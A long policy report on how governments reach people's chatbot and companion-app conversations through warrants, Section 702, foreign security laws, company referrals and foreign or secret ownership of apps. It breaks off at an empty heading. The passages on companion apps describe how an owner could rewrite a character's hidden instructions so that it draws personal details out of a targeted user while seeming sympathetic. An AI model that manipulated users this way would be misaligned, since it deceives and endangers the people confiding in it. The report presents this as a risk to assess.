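### The first known warrant for ChatGPT data

In September 2025 federal investigators in Maine got a warrant for ChatGPT data while trying to identify the administrator of dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material. They knew only an online username, but the suspect had told an undercover agent about his chats, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the warrant identified the account by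 that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's answers. It ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, login details, session histories and IP addresses for April 2025.

OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, and the government has arrested a suspect. Forbes, which first reported the warrant that October, called it the first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. There may be others that are still secret.

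In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Stanford legal scholar Pfefferkorn (2025) considered this warrant properly limited because only one account was likely to match. Pfefferkorn worried more about "reverse" warrants, in which the government asks for everyone who typed a certain phrase. Reverse warrants for location data had come to make up more than a quarter of Google's American warrants, and the company eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply.

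A reverse warrant for chats would produce many false alarms, like any search for rare people among millions of users. OpenAI requires police to unambiguously identify the accounts they want, which should rule out such a request, but no public case has tested how it would respond. The Supreme Court heard arguments about location warrants in Chatrie v. United States in April 2026. Pfefferkorn expected lawyers to keep arguing about chatbots however the court ruled.

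The largest known order came from a private lawsuit. Christakis writes that in December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan made OpenAI give twenty million ChatGPT conversations to the opposing lawyers in a copyright case. Nearly all of them belonged to people with no part in the dispute. No known warrant has covered nearly as many conversations, but the order shows that a judge may be willing to release them in bulk.

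### Does an AI company count as a covered provider?

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers companies that let people send or receive electronic communications, or that store or process data for the public. If a chat company does either, the police need a warrant to get conversations from it, and it may voluntarily give them to the government only in certain cases, such as an emergency. If it does neither, only the Fourth Amendment protects its users. Federal courts do not yet appear to have decided whether people can reasonably expect privacy in their chatbot histories.

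Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) clearly applies to these models. For over 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end, and have counted search queries as content. The government seems to agree that the SCA applies. The agent who applied for the ChatGPT warrant cited it, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an older application. The FBI also got a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Lawyers on a panel summarized by the law firm Perkins Coie also thought that many chatbots were probably covered.

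The best argument that chat companies aren't covered comes from FISA cases. In 2022 and 2023, the FISA courts looked at each service separately when deciding whether a company was a provider. The law firm ZwillGen concluded that a company has a better chance of resisting a directive if the service doesn't help users send or receive communications. A chat company could argue that its users aren't writing to anybody. This argument seems weak, because the company still stores and processes their data.

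Coverage under the SCA also has a drawback for users. Section 702 uses the SCA's definitions of both kinds of company, according to the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions*, so arguing that the SCA covers a company gives users a warrant requirement against the police but also exposes the company to intelligence directives.

In April 2024 Congress widened Section 702's definition of a provider to include any other service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. The wider definition would probably cover the inference provider that runs a companion app's model, and perhaps the owner of the data centre, even if a court decided that a chatbot isn't a communications service.

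Supporters said the change closed a gap that the FISA court's ruling had opened, and the Justice Department promised Congress that it would use the new wording only for the kind of company in that case. But Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Congress that the law now let the government compel help from "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations" (Goitein 2026). She has a point, since a later administration could drop the promise without changing the law. No public ruling or directive names an AI company, so the claim that Section 702 covers AI companies is an inference, though a strong one.

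### How Section 702 would reach a chat

Section 702 differs from a warrant because no judge approves the individual target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, with procedures for choosing targets, handling what agencies collect and searching it.
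2. The FISA court reviews these procedures and can approve them for up to a year.
3. Agency staff choose the targets, who must be foreigners reasonably believed to be outside the United States. They identify them by the email addresses or phone numbers they use.
4. The government directs a company to hand over those people's communications. The company can contest the directive in the FISA court.

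Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The law lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under a certification from March, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains.

The woman with the companion app could be a target if an American company held her chats. She is British and lives in Scotland, and the agencies would not have to suspect her of anything. They would only need to expect to obtain information relevant to American defence or foreign affairs, which a technician at a naval base might well have. The law makes no exception for allies, whatever the agencies do in practice. If she signed in with her email address, the app's maker could easily find her account, but the inference provider might receive her messages without any address to search for.

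Agencies may collect only communications to or from a target, so they could not order a company to hand over a stranger's chats just because the stranger had mentioned the target. Collecting chats would also pick up fewer Americans than collecting email does, because an email has a person at each end and a chat usually has only one. That difference disappears if an AI agent with access to the target's mailbox copies other people's emails into the conversation.

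### What the companies report

| Company and period | Requests for conversations | Requests for records only | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that requests for conversations were eleven times as common in early 2026 as they had been eighteen months earlier. In its report for late 2025, OpenAI said it had disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations, covering 84 accounts, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed data for both of the requests for conversations it received that half-year, which covered eight accounts.

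These numbers are small for products with so many users. Microsoft received 27,412 law enforcement requests about consumer accounts in the second half of 2025, about 89 times the total OpenAI received. Police may not yet be used to asking chat companies, or they may find it easier to read the chats on a suspect's phone.

Google's figures are less helpful because they don't separate Gemini from Gmail or Search. Its *Transparency Report* gives company-wide totals for each six-month period, and a public copy of the figures, *Google User Data Requests*, breaks them down by country and type of order.

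American law lets companies report national security demands only in wide ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for 2024. These ranges start at zero, so they don't show whether either company received any demands. But if OpenAI's report is right, American intelligence agencies used these powers on at most 249 of its accounts in those six months. Either they had little interest in ChatGPT conversations, or they were getting them in another way.

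### China

The two articles of Chinese law that Western governments cite most often are in the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any secrets of that work that they learn. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask them for the necessary support. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require". Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

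China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The agencies must follow a strict approval procedure, but the law doesn't require them to go to a judge. Companies in China also need official permission before they give data stored there to a foreign court or police force.

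Read broadly, these laws oblige any Chinese company to hand over whatever the agencies want and keep quiet about it. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, argued in the online journal Lawfare in 2017 that the intelligence law had moved from defence to offence by requiring citizens and companies to help. The text supports much of the broad reading. Article 7 covers everyone, has no exception for foreign users' data and includes a duty of secrecy.

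Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, reads the articles more narrowly. Cooperation must be "in accordance with law", and another article requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights. Article 7 is also a general statement of duty, of a kind common in Chinese laws, and does not itself create a procedure for demanding data. Huawei's lawyers made a similar argument to American regulators in 2018. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording hardly matters if no Chinese court would stop the security agencies from going beyond it. Daum also thinks Western critics give the law too much attention, because the Chinese state has many other ways to pressure a company.

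An older case supports Clarke and Daum on this last point. In 2004, before the intelligence law existed, the Chinese business of Yahoo, an American company, gave the authorities account details that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a summary of a censorship order to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

There is no public case of Chinese agencies using Article 7 to get a foreign user's conversations from a company. But the article requires secrecy, and Chinese companies don't publish counts of demands from their own state security agencies, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of whether this has happened. A company like DeepSeek, which stores its users' data in China, probably could not refuse a determined request.

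### Russia and Britain

Russian security agencies often don't need to ask a company for conversations. Under a system called SORM, phone and internet companies must install equipment that gives the FSB, the domestic security service, a direct connection to their networks. FSB officers are supposed to have a court order, but they don't have to show it to the company. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in Roman Zakharov v. Russia that this left people without adequate protection against abuse.

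Russian laws from 2016 require online services on an official register to keep the content of users' messages for up to six months, and records of who wrote to whom for longer. The services must also give the FSB what it needs to decrypt messages. The register is for services that carry or process internet users' messages, which could plausibly include a companion app. The dating app Tinder joined it in 2019, though its owner said it had not handed over any data. Russia also requires companies to store Russian citizens' personal data within the country, so a foreign service that obeyed would put that data within the FSB's reach.

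Britain also has broad powers, but more people check their use. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, MI5 or GCHQ needs a warrant from a senior minister, and a judicial commissioner, who has been a senior judge, must approve it. It is a crime for a company to reveal an interception warrant. Ministers can also order a company to keep the technical ability to hand over readable data. After the government reportedly gave Apple such an order, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British customers in February 2025. The Act covers foreign companies that serve people in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets there.

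### Orders across borders

American authorities can demand data that an American company stores abroad, though companies often reassure customers by telling them where they store data. In 2013, American prosecutors demanded a customer's emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won in an appeals court in 2016. In 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers, when ordered to, to hand over data they possess or control wherever they keep it. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement.

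The location of the server matters less than which company controls the data and which government can punish that company or its staff. A server in Frankfurt doesn't protect a German user's chats from American orders if an American company can retrieve them, or from Chinese pressure if engineers in Beijing can. Storing data in a country still matters because its police can search the building and fine the operator.

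Companies also divide their users by legal entity. OpenAI serves people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which requires an order under Irish law. Google has a similar arrangement for many of its services. But if the American parent can retrieve the Irish company's data, the CLOUD Act may still apply, and the parent could face an American order to disclose data that European privacy law requires it to protect. British users of ChatGPT are customers of OpenAI's American company, so the Irish requirement doesn't cover them.

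Governments have begun to bypass the slow diplomatic channels that foreign police used to depend on. A 2022 agreement under the CLOUD Act lets British agencies send orders for serious crime cases directly to American companies, and they had sent more than 20,000 by October 2024. Since August 2026, a judge in one EU country has been able to order data directly from a service's representative in another, who normally has ten days to provide it. The EU orders are for criminal cases, and lawyers may yet dispute whether they cover chat assistants.

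### When companies go to the police unasked

In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, its staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. She has said she used Claude as a diary. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February.

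Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, call this "proactive referral", meaning that a company reports a private conversation to the authorities without any request from them. They built a test for it from the rules that let therapists and email companies break confidentiality in an emergency. A referral cannot be justified unless:

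- it concerns serious harm to life or physical safety
- a person has reviewed the conversation and based the decision on facts in it
- the company passes on only the information needed
- the company has published in advance its procedure and the facts that decide a referral.

The harm should also be imminent and the target identifiable. Cheon and colleagues allow an exception, announced beforehand, for someone who is clearly preparing an attack but hasn't named a date or a victim. They recommend that companies send cases of self-harm to crisis services instead of the police, and tell users about a referral once the danger has passed. They also want a judge to approve any use of the conversation to punish the user for the words themselves.

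In October 2026 they compared this test with 27 public documents from six American companies.

| Company | Grounds for referral in its documents | Who decides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but its privacy policy adds rights and property | Trained staff | Law enforcement |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | Not specified | Government or law enforcement |
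| Meta | Emergencies, rights and property, fraud | Not specified | Law enforcement or government |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not specified | Law enforcement |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not specified | Not named |
| xAI | Rights, property and personal safety | Not specified | Not named |

OpenAI does best in the comparison, but only if its narrow safety notice overrides its broad privacy policy, and it hasn't said publicly which takes precedence. None of the six companies requires an identifiable target, publishes which facts decide a referral, or promises to tell the user afterwards. The three evaluators, who also wrote the paper, were unanimous on 41 of their 48 judgements. They read only public documents, so the companies may be more or less careful in practice than the comparison suggests.

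The main objection to such a strict test is that it would miss some attackers. OpenAI said it had found no credible and imminent plan in the Tumbler Ridge conversations, and it has since relaxed its rules so that it can refer a user to the police who hasn't stated a target, a method or a time. Looser rules will catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge killer, and more people who are venting or writing fiction. Nobody outside the companies can say how many, because the companies don't publish how often they refer users or how often those referrals turn out to be wrong.

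The test also fits intelligence cases badly. When OpenAI told the authorities about the Russian influence operation in Latin America, no life was in danger, so the referral would fail the test's first condition. Yet the operators were hardly confiding in ChatGPT as a patient confides in a therapist, and few people would want the company to keep their secret. But clauses broad enough to allow that report, such as those on protecting rights, property or the public, could also allow a report about a dissident or a careless engineer. American law limits what a covered company may disclose voluntarily, but the company is the first to judge whether a disclosure is allowed.

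Under China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a provider that finds a user doing something illegal with its service must act against the user, keep the records and report to the authorities. Chinese law treats some political speech as a crime, so this duty can cover conversations that involve no violence.

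## What does foreign ownership of an app change?

A government that controls the company behind an app can copy whatever is on the servers without sending the company an order or asking a judge, and the copying won't appear in any transparency report. It can also change the product. For example, it could rewrite the hidden instructions that tell a companion character what to ask next, whereas a warrant gets the police what a user has already typed.

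Intelligence and police agencies have secretly controlled companies that sold private communications. Two cases are well documented, and American officials have alleged a third.

### Companies that governments ran in secret

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold governments machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, citing an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. They paid about $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein hid their identities.

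The new owners had the NSA help design the machines. The output looked random, but the pattern behind it repeated sooner than it should have, so codebreakers who knew this could read a message in seconds instead of months. More than 120 countries used the company's products. In the 1980s, messages from its machines made up about 40% of the foreign government traffic that the NSA decoded. The Americans read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis that began in 1979 and passed Argentine ones to Britain during the Falklands War.

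Most of Crypto's employees did not know who owned it, and this caused trouble. In 1977 the chief executive dismissed an engineer who had apparently repaired the weakness in Syria's machines after the Syrians complained. A new recruit later designed an encryption method that was too strong for the NSA, and the company built 50 machines with it before managers stopped production. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, after Iran jailed a Crypto salesman for nine months, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the company had ties to the West.

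The FBI ran a smaller and much shorter scheme. In 2018 it shut down Phantom Secure, which sold encrypted phones to criminals. A developer who was working on a replacement called Anom then offered it to the bureau in the hope of a lighter sentence. Anom phones hid a messaging app behind a working calculator. The app secretly attached a key to each message and sent a copy to a server, where investigators could read it. By June 2021, when the police revealed the operation, they had collected 27 million messages from about 12,000 phones and arrested more than 800 people.

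The FBI didn't read messages from Anom phones in the United States. For messages from phones elsewhere, it relied on another country, which Cox has identified as Lithuania, to host the server, get a court order there and send the data three times a week. So US law constrained the FBI even though it secretly ran the company.

The third case is ToTok, a free messaging and calling app that spread quickly in the United Arab Emirates, where the authorities blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials, citing a classified assessment, described ToTok as a spying tool of the Emirati government. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who examined the app for the newspaper, found no hidden malicious code. ToTok did what it claimed to do, and users gave it access to their contacts, microphone, camera and location. Apple and Google removed it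 from their stores. One of its creators and the Emirati telecoms regulator denied that it spied on anyone. The United States has never published the assessment, so the accusation rests on unnamed officials, although Wardle's findings are consistent with what they said.

Crypto AG's owners had to plant a flaw because customers' messages never passed through the company. A chat company already receives every message in readable form, so its owner would not need to plant a flaw. A couple of employees with access to the stored conversations might be enough to collect them, and an outside researcher who examined the app's code would find nothing unusual.

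### Grindr

Private Chinese businesses owned Grindr, TikTok and DeepSeek, and the disputes over these apps are about whether the Chinese state could use those businesses or already had. Nobody has shown that a government secretly owned any of the three companies.

Beijing Kunlun Tech, a games company, bought a majority of the dating app Grindr in 2016 and the rest in 2018. It did not ask for a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that can block foreign takeovers on security grounds. Grindr held users' private messages, locations and, if they chose to enter it, HIV status. In some countries or jobs, just having an account could expose a person to blackmail.

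Reuters reported in 2019, citing former employees, that Grindr's owner, Kunlun, had given engineers in Beijing access to the personal information of millions of Americans, including messages and HIV status. Reuters found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. CFIUS told Kunlun that its ownership of Grindr was a security risk but did not publish its reasons. Kunlun sold the app in 2020 to an American-led group for about $608 million.

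The sale closed one way of getting the data, but others remained. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Grindr users' locations had been for sale through an advertising network since at least 2017, under both the Chinese owner and the American one. In 2021 a Catholic newsletter, The Pillar, used commercial records of this kind to expose a senior American priest, who resigned. After the sale, Kunlun also launched Linky AI, the companion app that rewards users for sharing photos and personal details.

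### TikTok

TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and American politicians had worried about it since at least 2019. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News published details from recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, in which staff said that engineers in China had access to data about American users. TikTok had told Congress that a security team based in the United States decided who got access.

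That October, Forbes reported that a ByteDance team in China had planned to use the app to monitor the locations of particular Americans. The company denied it. In December, ByteDance admitted that employees had looked up the data of at least two journalists, from BuzzFeed News and the Financial Times, and of some people connected to them. The employees wanted to know who was leaking documents, so they compared the reporters' IP addresses with those of ByteDance staff to see who had been in the same place. They did not find the source, and the company dismissed four people, two of them in China.

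This is the best-documented misuse in any of the three disputes. It shows that staff could look up a named person, and that the company's earlier denial was wrong. But ByteDance was protecting its own secrets, and nothing in its account involves the Chinese government. Yintao Yu, a former executive, made a separate allegation that does involve the government. He said in a 2023 lawsuit that members of a Communist Party committee had used special access to follow protesters in Hong Kong in 2018. ByteDance denied this, and no court has found it to be true.

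Since 2021, a company owned by Chinese state bodies has also held 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary, with the right to appoint a director. ByteDance says the stake has no effect on its business outside China.

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, or app stores and hosting companies would be barred from supporting the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 without dissent. The justices accepted that China might not yet have used ByteDance to get American users' data, but thought the government could reasonably infer that it might do so. The court held that this risk was enough to justify the law, so it did not have to decide whether any spying had happened.

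European regulators also acted without proof of spying. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could reach European users' data and TikTok had not shown that Chinese law protected it as well as European law does. TikTok had told the commission for years that it did not store this data in China, but shortly before the decision it admitted finding that some had been on Chinese servers. The company said it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data, had never given them any, and would appeal.

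President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement of the American law while his administration negotiated a sale. TikTok signed an agreement to form a US joint venture in December 2025, according to NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025), and the new company took over in January 2026. The cloud company Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, each hold 15% of it. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and users kept the same app, according to an article in Techdirt's *bytedance* archive.

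TikTok's American venture now controls American users' data, which it keeps in Oracle's cloud, and Americans hold most seats on its board. ByteDance still runs advertising and online shopping for the American app, and outsiders can't easily tell how much user data that requires. A congressional committee on China called the venture's security chief, Will Farrell, to testify in September 2026. The News International's *TikTok chief security officer to testify before US House amid regulatory scrutiny* (2026) described this as the first major congressional inquiry since the restructuring.

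After the deal, TikTok still has an investor with ties to a foreign state. MGX, which owns 15%, is chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser. One of its founding partners is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that press reports had linked to ToTok. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Owning a minority share doesn't entitle an investor to read users' messages, and nobody has shown that MGX has tried. But if a 19.9% stake gives ByteDance too much influence, MGX's 15% presumably deserves scrutiny too.

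### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a more direct test because it makes a chat assistant. When its app became popular worldwide in January 2025, its privacy policy stated that the company stored personal information, including users' prompts and uploaded files, on servers in China, so there is no need to infer from the company's ownership that data might go there.

DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 while the country's privacy regulator investigated. In April the regulator reported that the company had sent users' data to several firms in China and the United States without proper consent. DeepSeek had sent the text of prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. It said it had used Volcano's services to improve security and the app's design, and that it had stopped sending the prompts. The regulator told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed,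 and downloads resumed later that month.

The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent chat text to another Chinese company, but there is no sign in its finding that a government received the text. This kind of transfer is ordinary, since app makers everywhere use outside cloud companies. The regulator objected that DeepSeek had not told users or asked their permission.

The link to China Mobile is weaker evidence. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that Feroot Security, a Canadian company, had found heavily disguised code on DeepSeek's web login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that American regulators had barred from operating in the United States. Independent researchers confirmed the code was there. They saw no data going to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but couldn't rule it out for other users. The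 code appeared to be part of a system for checking users' identity through their phone company, which would be useful for customers in China. Such a check would reveal who had an account but wouldn't reveal what they had typed.

Italy's data protection regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data in January 2025, after the company told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop transferring German users' data to China or withdraw the app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as unlawful because DeepSeek had not shown that the data had adequate protection in China.

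The most serious allegation came that same month, when an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations and sharing user information with the state's surveillance system. The official gave no details that outsiders could check. China's foreign ministry had earlier said that the government would never ask companies to collect or store data illegally. That does not rule out demands made under China's intelligence law, which would be legal.

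DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so other companies can run them. When someone uses a DeepSeek model through an American inference provider, their conversations don't go to DeepSeek. An American-owned app, however, may send its users' text to a Chinese provider without their knowledge. For conversation data, who runs the app and the servers therefore matters more than which country the model's developer is from.

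### Who owns the companion apps?

People confide more in companion apps than in a short-video app. Chip Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA, argues that this makes the owners of companion apps a concern. He works on intelligence at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit that studies competition with other countries in AI. In a 2026 SpyCast podcast interview, *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool*, he named Xiaoice and Talkie as popular Chinese examples and said that Xiaoice had about 660 million users. Xiaoice began as a Microsoft project, and most of its users are in Asia.

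| App | Owner | Where the owner is based |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Octave Fund I, if the court approves the sale | New York |
| Replika | Luka | San Francisco |
| Talkie | MiniMax, through its subsidiary Subsup in Singapore | Shanghai |
| Xiaoice | A company that Microsoft spun off in 2020 | Beijing |
| Linky AI | Kunlun, through a subsidiary in Singapore | Beijing |

Talkie is the most important Chinese-owned companion app for users in the West. Its app and website had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026, and it is particularly popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). Usher gives 11 million as the number of American users, but that is probably the worldwide total. He also dates the launch to 2019, while Reuters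 dates it to 2023. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, together brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024.

A user who looks up the maker may not see a Chinese company. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the developer as Subsup, which is based in Singapore. Alibaba was a major investor in MiniMax, according to The Star's *Chinese AI social media apps see demand rise in overseas markets* (2024), and MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. This structure is not unusual for a technology company, but it means that "foreign-owned" can describe a subsidiary, its parent or the parent's investors, each possibly in a different country.

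On 25 November 2026 news broke that Apple had removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide. Reporters from ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had told Apple that the app's characters sent sexual and abusive messages to children. Apple cited sexual content as its reason, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Faisal's *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (2026) reports that tracking by the site CompanionHunt suggests the app had disappeared by 18 November from all 51 national stores that had offered it. Copies already on iPhones still worked, and the app remained on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times.

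The removal does not show where Talkie's conversations go. That same week Reuters reported a separate problem with links that business customers had sent to MiniMax's models, but Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) noted that nobody had established a technical connection between the two. Mozilla's *Talkie Soulful AI* (2024), a review by the foundation behind the Firefox browser, had already given the app a privacy warning and advised people not to trust it with personal information. There is no public evidence that MiniMax has given Talkie conversations to the Chinese government.

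The company's documents do show how much material it could have. Users of Talkie and Xingye spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on the apps, according to Prokerala's report on the investigation. Someone who talks to a character for that long every day will probably mention their job, family and worries without being asked. According to Faisal, the makers also designed the app to deepen emotional bonds, for the ordinary commercial reason that attached users come back.

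Character.AI's bankruptcy sale shows how easily a store of conversations can change owners. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning bidder belongs entirely to Octave Fund I, a venture fund, and that $24.7 million of its bid was in cash. Disney bought a licence to some of the technology, without the users' data. If the main sale falls through, Immersive Holdings will be next in line for the platform, including the chats.

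According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, an earlier version of the Character.ai sale depended on a court order to transfer users' chats without asking for their consent again. An app can therefore change owners after a user has chosen it because of who owned it.

The bid for Character.AI was less, after adjusting for inflation, than the CIA and its German partner paid for Crypto AG. A foreign intelligence service would have difficulty buying such a company openly, since CFIUS could intervene as it did with Grindr. It would do better to invest through a fund, because although Character.AI had to name the firm behind its bidder, a fund's own investors often remain private.

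### The case for treating ownership as a security risk

In a notice about foreign-made phone apps published on 31 March 2026, the FBI (2026) warned that apps with infrastructure in China are subject to Chinese security laws, which could let the government reach users' data. Some of the apps store data, including the prompts that people type, in China for as long as their developers think necessary. An app with access to a phone's contacts can also collect the names, addresses and phone numbers of people who have never used it. The FBI did not name any app or describe a case in which the Chinese government had obtained data this way, and it acknowledged that the risks are not specific to foreign apps.

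Usher argues that the risk goes beyond stored data, because a companion app does much of the work of an officer who recruits spies. Such an officer has to meet people, find out what worries them and judge how to approach them, and can meet only a few in a day, but the app talks to everyone who uses it. Usher thinks that Chinese companies might have to give intelligence services a way into particular users' conversations as well as copies of old ones. He also worries that services may soon launch companion apps of their own that look commercial, much as the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the cipher machine maker Crypto AG.

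Experiments on malicious chatbots show that such a design can draw out personal details. An app's owner is best placed to use it because the owner can change the instructions for a single account. If the woman with the companion app came to an intelligence service's attention, her character could start asking how her new job was going, and this would look like sympathy to her.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that generally takes a hard line on China, makes a wider case in *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), citing Chinese rules that required companies to limit users' emotional dependency by 15 July 2026 and to undergo security assessments for large services. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or changed their companion features in response, but Chinese companies may still offer different products abroad.

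The foundation wants the US Federal Trade Commission, which has been investigating companion chatbots, to share its findings with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. It suggests copying the US process for reviewing foreign investment in telecoms. This seems sensible because the agencies would then have to look at how particular companies handle data. But the comparison with China is weaker evidence than the title suggests. China's rules address how companions affect people in China, and a government can worry about lonely teenagers at home without planning to spy on people abroad.

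### The case against

None of these warnings cites an instance of an intelligence service using a chat assistant or companion app through its owner. The FBI wrote of potential access, and Usher repeatedly said that he worried. When the interviewer asked about North Korea, he said he had no specific evidence. *The US-China AI Companion Race*, an essay on ChinaTalk, forecasts that companions will be behind the most effective intelligence operations by 2030.

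Secrecy explains part of the lack of evidence. Crypto AG's ownership took fifty years to come out, although newspapers had reported suspicions long before. But the same argument could be made against any foreign company, and a lack of evidence can't support an accusation. Chinese staff have been able to reach the data, Chinese law lets the state demand it, and at least one company misled people about who had access. These facts show a risk, but not that the Chinese state has used chat products to gather intelligence.

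Another argument against focusing on owners is that a government can buy similar data. This is largely true of location records. The German and Belgian samples showed that a stranger could follow NATO and EU staff without owning any app, and the sale of Grindr didn't stop the trade in its users' locations. The argument is weaker for conversations, because buyers of chat text can't ask for a particular person's log, while an owner holds every log and can search by name.

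Critics also suspect that trade and politics drive the restrictions. Masnick (2026), in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again*, argued that the supposed security concerns about TikTok vanished once a controlling stake went to the president's allies, though ByteDance was still a shareholder. China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) quoted experts who reached a similar conclusion when Washington lifted its ban on TikTok on federal devices. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

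Critics have a point about how the US government behaved. A security rule that depends on the buyer's connections will not persuade people in other countries, and American companies gain when Chinese rivals lose access to the market. But politicians' motives don't settle whether the risk was real. ByteDance employees did look up journalists. Moving the data to Oracle should also make it harder for an engineer in Beijing to reach.

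ChatGPT and Replika are foreign-owned apps for users outside the United States, such as the woman in Scotland. The two best-documented cases of governments secretly running such companies involved American agencies. Britain's alliance with the United States doesn't rule out similar spying, because Crypto AG's customers included American allies.

The Special Competitive Studies Project recommends that the United States ban companion apps from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, publicise the risks and require app stores to label where companions come from. The labels would help only if they gave the parent company's country, since Talkie's would otherwise read "Singapore". The project also recommends that the government explore using companions to collect foreign intelligence of its own, according to NewsUSA's *What AI Companions Mean for National Security*.

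Usher told SpyCast that people who spy for the CIA wake up frightened in the middle of the night and want to talk to their case officer, and that a digital case officer could calm and advise them at any hour. He wants human officers to stay involved and would rule out honeypots. The interviewer wondered whether these limits would put the United States at a disadvantage against Russia, China and Iran.

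## Can conversations be stolen or intercepted?

A government that cannot buy conversations, order a company to hand them over or take control of its owner may still be able to steal them. In November 2026 the American security company Dragos reported that intruders had copied requests from three companies that run AI models, and that other people had read users' prompts without breaking into anything. Nobody has publicly tied any of these people to a government.

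### Bait in two million prompts

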